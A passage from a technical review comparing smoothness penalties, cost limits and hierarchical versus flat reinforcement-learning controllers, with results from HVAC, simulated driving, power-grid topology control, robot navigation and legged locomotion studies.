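For motors that move continuously, the hazard is often a jittery command. In 2021, Siddharth Mysore and colleagues introduced CAPS, which many later studies use for comparison. As *POISE* (2026) explains, CAPS penalises an agent when its actions differ between consecutive states, or between a state and slightly altered copies of it. The second penalty keeps sensor noise from making the motors jitter.

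These penalties go into the training objective of the policy and leave the task reward unchanged. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the penalty on consecutive states and increase it gradually. After k of K training steps, their method, CATS, minimises

ordinary loss + (k/K) × λ × (average squared change in action).

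The agent can therefore learn the task before it has to act smoothly. Ahn and colleagues prove that this penalty also limits how much actions differ between states that can lead to the same next state. This helps explain why the agent copes with noise without the second penalty.

The results below give the return, then a score for rapid oscillation, where lower is better.

| Simulated robot and algorithm | No smoothing | CAPS | CATS |
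|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411; 1.46 | 1,873; 1.22 | 2,973; 0.13 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656; 2.29 | 3,482; 2.26 | 4,251; 0.56 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510; 1.68 | 3,626; 0.51 | 4,071; 0.41 |

CAPS almost eliminated the difference between smooth and rough control in some tasks and barely helped in others. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) found that CAPS cut the oscillation score in a lunar-landing task from 1.81 to 0.70 while the return rose from 228 to 249. A later method, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), reduced oscillation on average by 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC. Smoothing can also reduce performance. In simulated driving, *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reports far smoother steering than CAPS but slightly worse performance on the driving task.

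Less smooth commands do not necessarily mean more starts. In the cold fortnight, SAC's heat-pump commands changed about twice as much from step to step as the built-in controller's, yet the compressor never restarted. For a machine that is either on or off, the squared change is 1 at every switch and 0 otherwise, so the smoothness penalty becomes a switching penalty. Increasing the penalty gradually might still be worthwhile, because it lets the agent find a useful schedule before the full penalty applies.

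### Limits in place of weights

With a cost limit, the engineer doesn't have to search for a penalty weight. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm takes a power budget and finds a separate weight for each vehicle and task.

The method depends on a limit the agent can meet. Liebeskind and colleagues set the limit on discomfort to zero, but episodes could begin with the house already too cold or too warm. The weight therefore rose until it reached its cap of 100 in every training run. These are the results for SAC:

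| Treatment of comfort | Electricity (kWh per square metre) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Fixed weight of 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| Limit of zero, weight capped at 100 | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The researchers had chosen the final weight themselves when they set the cap. A limit of six compressor starts a day would avoid this problem because the agent can meet it.

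*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of keeping simulated offices comfortable with PPO. One used a penalty with a fixed weight, another adjusted the weight, and the third, projection, used a model to replace each action with the nearest one that should keep the rooms within their comfort bands. In the table, total loss includes discomfort, energy costs and carbon emissions, and all figures are in thousandths.

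| Treatment | Discomfort after 50,000 steps | Discomfort after 3 million | Total loss after 50,000 steps | Total loss after 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 47.1 |
| Adjusted weight | 21.3 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 61.4 | 57.2 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, which matters if the agent has to learn in an occupied building. Its total loss fell to 40.0 after 1.2 million steps but then rose again as energy use increased. The researchers don't know why, and they had only two runs of this length for each treatment. They suggest that the agent learns as if it had carried out its own action, when the building received the replacement action. A dwell-time mask would avoid this mismatch, because the agent can pick only actions that the machine will carry out.

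Chen and colleagues also explain when a fixed penalty can work. The shadow price of a requirement is how much the objective worsens when the requirement is made slightly stricter. A good optimiser meets the requirement if the penalty is above that price, but scores better by violating it if the penalty is below. The shadow price differs between buildings, so a penalty weight chosen for some buildings can fail in a new one. With model predictive control, the weight that performed best on 30 training cases was 3.9% worse than a hard constraint on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix.

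For the simulated chillers, a penalty of about 16 points per swap would make four-hour runs score better than five-minute runs. But one-hour runs would still outscore four-hour runs until the penalty reached about 178 points, six times the largest balance bonus available in one step. At that penalty, an agent exploring at random would lose thousands of points per episode, which may be why the chiller team's agents learned nothing useful from penalties.

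### What a hierarchy still adds

| Remedy | Prevents two switches in quick succession? | Main choices | Response to a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per start | No | Price | Next time step |
| Smoothness penalty | No | Weight and when to increase it | Next time step, though perhaps too gently |
| Cost limit | No, it limits an average | Limit, and how the weight adjusts | Next time step |
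| Mask with a minimum dwell time | Yes, even during training | Dwell time and emergency exceptions | After the dwell time, unless an exception applies |
| One policy that chooses durations | No, if short holds are allowed | Longest hold; charge or budget | After the hold |
| Chiller hierarchy | No, as it allowed five-minute holds | Longest hold; division of the reward | On and off after the hold, water temperature at the next step |

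The hierarchy's ability to adjust the water temperature during a hold is valuable, but a flat agent can do the same if its mask blocks only the on-off action. The agent can still change the temperature every five minutes.

A hierarchy may still explore better. Suppose a flat agent must keep each setting for two hours and then flips a coin at every step to decide whether to change it. Its runs will average only slightly over two hours, and it will almost never reach four, because that takes 24 flips in a row that come up the same way, a chance of about one in 17 million. An agent that picks durations at random tries four-hour runs often, so it will probably find out much sooner if four hours is better than two. The same mask can protect the machine with either agent.

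## Reports from driving, power grids and robots

An agent driving a car stuck behind slow traffic has to give up some reward for several seconds before it can earn more. An agent controlling a compressor that ought to run for four hours has a similar exploration problem. Engineers have compared the reward earned by hierarchical and flat agents on driving and other tasks outside cooling, and some also counted accidents or blackouts.

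### Overtaking on a simulated highway

Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025), in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simulator where one slow car drives ahead and another blocks the next lane. To get past, the agent has to brake and then change lanes twice. In the hierarchy, a high-level agent sets a target lane and speed, and a low-level agent picks one of nine combinations of steering and acceleration. A flat agent, with no hierarchy, picks directly from the same nine. All the agents learned from the same reward, which mainly gives points for driving at close to 15 metres per second and subtracts 10 points for an accident.

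| 300 test drives | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped the slow traffic | 0% | 97.67% |
| Had an accident | 0% | 2.33% |
| Average speed (metres per second) | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Average total reward | 3.32 | 13.20 |

The flat agent learned to follow the slow car at a safe distance. The hierarchy learned to overtake, which earned four times the reward but led to an accident in seven drives. A successful overtake earns about 10 points more than following, while an accident loses 10 points plus whatever the rest of the drive would have earned. With these rewards, overtaking would earn more than following even if two attempts in five ended in an accident. Unlike the chiller hierarchy, this one came closer than the flat agent to the behaviour with the highest reward, but that behaviour was more dangerous than following.

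Zhang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical agent's advantage to better exploration, and making the flat agent explore more did not help it. But they list a discount factor of 0.8, at which a reward ten steps away counts for 0.11 of an immediate one, and they do not report trying a higher value. During its training, the high-level agent could set a new goal only after the car reached the last one, so ten of its decisions covered far more road than ten of the flat agent's. If the discount applied once per decision, the high-level agent gave more weight to rewards farther down the road. The flat agent may have given those rewards too little weight for overtaking to be worthwhile. The high-level agent also had help from a hand-written planner, which steered the car during this stage of training.

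### How much of the safety comes from the controller

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) gave the same safety rule to flat and hierarchical agents on a simulated three-lane highway. The rule requires a car to keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can slow by 5 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop and a car ahead travelling at 20 needs 40, so the gap must exceed 50 metres plus a margin.

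De Cooman and Suykens trained one flat and three hierarchical designs, ten times each, with the same reward and safety rule. The rule limits each command, and for the hierarchical agents it also prevents an unsafe manoeuvre from starting and ends one that becomes unsafe. None of the agents crashed during training or evaluation, so a hierarchy could not have reduced the number of crashes in this experiment. They did not train an agent without the rule, so the number of crashes it prevented is unknown.

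The hierarchy did improve comfort. Its lane changes took about five seconds each, while the flat agent's varied widely and were often too abrupt, even though its training included a smoothness penalty. The reward has no term for a gentle lane change, and its penalty for distance from the centre of a lane probably favours fast changes. The designers had written the five-second lane change into the option by hand, so the gentler changes don't show that hierarchy itself corrected a faulty reward. The fixed duration works like a minimum dwell time, and a flat agent with a limit on its sideways speed might have done as well.

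Too much hierarchy made the driving worse. An agent that could carry out only one manoeuvre at a time learned slowly and could not accelerate while changing lanes. The best design used options only for lane changes and set the speed directly at every step. It earned the highest average reward, and its results varied least between training runs.

Other driving hierarchies also depend heavily on what the designers put into the two levels. In *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), a learned high-level policy switches between planners that compute the car's path by optimisation. This policy earned more reward than any single planner, but the slowest planner had fewer collisions on its own. That planner almost never finished within the 50-second limit, so the high-level policy gave up some safety for speed.

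*Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving* (2021) places a hand-written program above learned manoeuvres. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say that the program contains safety rules and that formal verification is used to check safety. They call the existing work on safe hierarchical reinforcement learning "quite limited". *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers seven two-level designs and credits the split into levels with improving "provable safety". In De Cooman and Suykens's study, though, only the braking rule resembles a proof, and it protected the flat agent too.

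The argument about saving labour goes back at least to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (2020). It argues that a single network for the whole driving task needs a complicated reward, while the reward for one manoeuvre is easy to design. The engineer then writes several simple rewards instead of a complicated one. The choice of reward can matter a great deal in driving. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), one reward design kept the collision rate between 0.15 and 0.25 during training, while the rate for two rivals levelled off near 1.0 with similar progress along their routes.

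### Deciding when to act on a power grid

When a power line carries too much current, operators can sometimes relieve it by changing how lines, generators and consumers connect inside a substation. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control*, Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof (2023) trained agents to do this on a simulated grid with 14 substations. Each run simulates up to 28 days in five-minute steps and ends early if there is a blackout. The agents can choose from 106 settings across seven of the substations.

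A fixed rule at the top keeps the agent from acting while every line is below 95% of its limit. Otherwise, the full hierarchy uses one policy to choose a substation and another to choose its setting. A mixed version learns to choose the substation, then simulates every setting there and takes the best. The flat agents choose directly from all 106 settings. All the learning agents receive the same reward, which is higher when the lines are further below their limits.

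The researchers tested the agents on 200 scenarios, first without random line failures and then with two a day. The maximum survival time is 8,064 steps.

| Agent | Steps survived, no failures | Steps survived, with failures | Scenarios completed, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hierarchy, PPO | 7,720 | 5,125 | 68 |
| Mixed hierarchy, PPO | 8,064 | 4,053 | 44 |
| Mixed hierarchy, SAC | 7,821 | 2,429 | 5 |
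| Flat, PPO | 7,782 | 3,688 | 26 |
| Flat, SAC | 7,523 | 4,278 | 48 |
| Simulation of all settings, no learning | 7,659 | 911 | 0 |

The full hierarchy survived 20% longer than the best flat agent when there were line failures, but the flat PPO agent survived slightly longer when there were none. The researchers trained each kind of agent 12 times and tested the version that had done best on separate validation scenarios, which also helps methods whose training is erratic. With line failures, some of the full hierarchy's training runs earned the highest returns of any agent and others the lowest.

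This hierarchy also differs from the one that controlled the chillers. The choice of substation lasts a single step, so it narrows the agent's options without making any decision last longer. The only slow decision is whether to act, and every agent makes it by the same 95% rule, including those that Manczak and colleagues treat as non-hierarchical. Their comparison therefore cannot show what the rule contributes to survival.

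The hierarchy changed the grid's connections less often than both flat agents only when lines failed. It then made about 13 changes per 1,000 steps, compared with 18 for flat SAC and 20 for flat PPO. Without line failures, it made changes 11 times as often as flat SAC.

The average reward per step hardly reflected how well the agents kept the power on. With line failures, the average was 0.862 for the full hierarchy and 0.858 for the agent that only simulated settings, although the hierarchy kept the grid running more than five times as long. Manczak and colleagues conclude that the reward could be improved.

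Other grid controllers divide the work differently. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes the winner of a 2020 competition, in which a high-level policy proposed a target arrangement of the grid and a low-level policy chose the order of the changes. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023), the top level again activates the lower levels only when a line's loading passes a threshold, but each substation has its own agent.

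*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) places a learned policy above a fixed safety module. The module simulates each proposed change one step ahead, and if any line would exceed 98% of its limit, it leaves the grid unchanged. The module is a shield, and it could check a flat agent's choices in the same way. Like other one-step shields, it can miss problems that build up slowly. If a line is already overloaded, leaving the grid unchanged may be more dangerous than making the proposed change.

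### Finding a target without a map

In *Sensor-Based Navigation Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gebauer, Dengler and Bennewitz (2021) trained a wheeled robot to find a pole in an unfamiliar building using a laser scanner. The robot has no map and does not know where the pole is. The top layer of its controller picks a point up to a metre away, the middle layer picks a closer point and a speed, and the bottom layer drives the wheels. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the pole in time without hitting anything.

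In simulated rooms, the hierarchical agent succeeded in 96.9% of 1,000 runs and a flat agent in 66.4%. In mazes, the figures were 58.1% and 34.2%. Gebauer and colleagues do not separate collisions from timeouts, so it is unclear how much safer the hierarchical agent was. Both agents were also penalized for collisions, so the experiment did not test whether a hierarchy avoids obstacles without that penalty.

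The flat agent received the same reward as the hierarchy's top layer, but the middle and bottom layers also earned points for progress towards their goals. The hierarchy took less direct routes, with path efficiency in successful maze runs averaging 78% of the ideal, compared with 89% for the flat agent. To get smoother routes, the team planned to add reward terms that penalise large turns, which is ordinary reward engineering.

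The researchers then ran the hierarchy on a real robot, and it reached the pole in all 15 attempts. This is encouraging for a controller trained entirely in simulation, but 15 straight successes would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were above 10%. The researchers did not test the flat agent on the robot.

### Learning to walk before learning where to go

In *Hierarchical Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for a Simulated Four-Legged Agent*, Zai El Amri, Hermes and Schilling (2022) used a heavier version of the ant from the maze experiments. They first trained it to walk to random targets, using a shaped reward that rewarded speed towards the target and penalised large joint commands. For the next two tasks, they kept the hierarchy's low-level controllers fixed and trained only the high level. One task gave a reward only for reaching a target. The other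 was a maze with rewards at two points along the way and at the end.

Some designs have a single controller at each level and others have one for each leg. The table gives success rates on flat ground.

| Design | Reached the target | Solved the maze, untrained at start | Solved the maze, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, single controller | 0.5% | 0% | 17% |
| Flat, one per leg | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
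| Hierarchy, single at both levels | 45% | – | 19% |
| Hierarchy, single high level, one low level per leg | 99.6% | – | 50% |
| Hierarchy, one per leg at both levels | 82% | – | 26% |

On the first of these tasks, only the hierarchies were pretrained, so their advantage could come from having already learned to walk. The maze is a better test because the team also pretrained some flat agents. With a single controller at each level, the hierarchy solved the maze barely more often than the pretrained flat agent, although it collected more of the rewards along the way. A shared high level clearly helped when the legs had separate controllers, perhaps because it coordinated them.

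The sparse reward worked because an engineer had already written a shaped reward for walking. This still saves effort if the same walking reward can be used for several later tasks. But hierarchy alone did not make the movement gentler. On the original walking task, the hierarchy with single controllers used 41% more power than the equivalent flat agent, though power use fell when each leg had its own low-level controller.

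Walking robots are still usually trained with long lists of reward terms. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) notes that most methods reward following commands and add terms for stability, safety, energy use and quality of motion. *SSR* (2026) uses three weighted groups of terms, including two that penalise abrupt changes in the robot's actions. Dividing the controller does not necessarily shorten the list. *FORGE* (2026) first generates a simplified motion and then has the whole body carry it out, but training still uses rewards for the task, step timing, gait shape and general regularity.

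*Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) compares several control architectures for a humanoid under the same reward. That reward adds five terms to the standard ones for walking, including terms for foot timing and sliding, and the researchers designed it so that every architecture could do the task. Engineers can also reduce the number of reward terms without using a hierarchy. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that such rewards often have more than 20 terms, but that a much smaller set worked for two humanoid robots and three standard algorithms.

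### Sorting fruit from written instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) added a second model that breaks a long task into short instructions for the first, based on the scene. The flat system gives the whole task directly to the same vision-language-action model.

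In a test on a real two-armed robot, the task was to put fruit on plates of matching colour. Over five trials, the best hierarchy placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, a simple hierarchy placed 9 and the flat system placed 3. The gap between 12 and 9 could easily be due to chance, but each simulated result below comes from 1,000 trials.

| Success in simulation | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks that need reasoning |
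|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78% | 67% | 81% |
| Simple hierarchy | 70% | 41% | 66% |
| Flat | 70% | 25% | 51% |

The simple hierarchy did not help with short tasks, which resemble the ones the low-level model had trained on. On longer tasks, results depended on how the two levels worked together. In simulation, the best system used a success detector to decide when an instruction was complete and drew on lessons from earlier attempts. It also received information about which objects were touching, which a real robot would not have. The real-robot version used camera images instead.

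Holding each instruction for too long made the robot run out of time, and Hu and colleagues recommend checking every four to eight seconds when the interval is fixed. They did not measure collisions, excessive force or damage. The comparison also had no task reward to hold constant, because the high-level model was not trained by reinforcement learning and the low-level model was the same throughout.

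### What the flat agents lacked

These studies are good evidence that two-level controllers can work, and some show how a designer can reuse a manoeuvre or a walking skill instead of tuning a new reward. They are weaker evidence that hierarchy caused the improvement, because the hierarchical agents usually had knowledge or training that the flat ones lacked.

| Study | Same task reward? | What only the hierarchy had | Safety measure |
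|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | A hand-written planner during training | Accidents |
| De Cooman and Suykens | Yes | Hand-written manoeuvres | Crashes |
| Manczak and colleagues | Yes | Settings grouped by substation | Time until a blackout |
| Gebauer and colleagues | Partly | Progress rewards for the lower layers | Arrival without a collision |
| Zai El Amri and colleagues | Yes, after the walking task | Pretraining, except in part of the maze test | None |
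| Hu and colleagues | No reward in the comparison | A second model to plan the task | None |

No deployed system in these reports shows that hierarchy makes control safe when the reward is unchanged. Only two of the studies in the table used real robots, and neither compared the safety of flat and hierarchical control on them. The live cooling trials were closer to everyday operation, but they relied on hand-written rules for the slow decisions and an explicit limit on switching.
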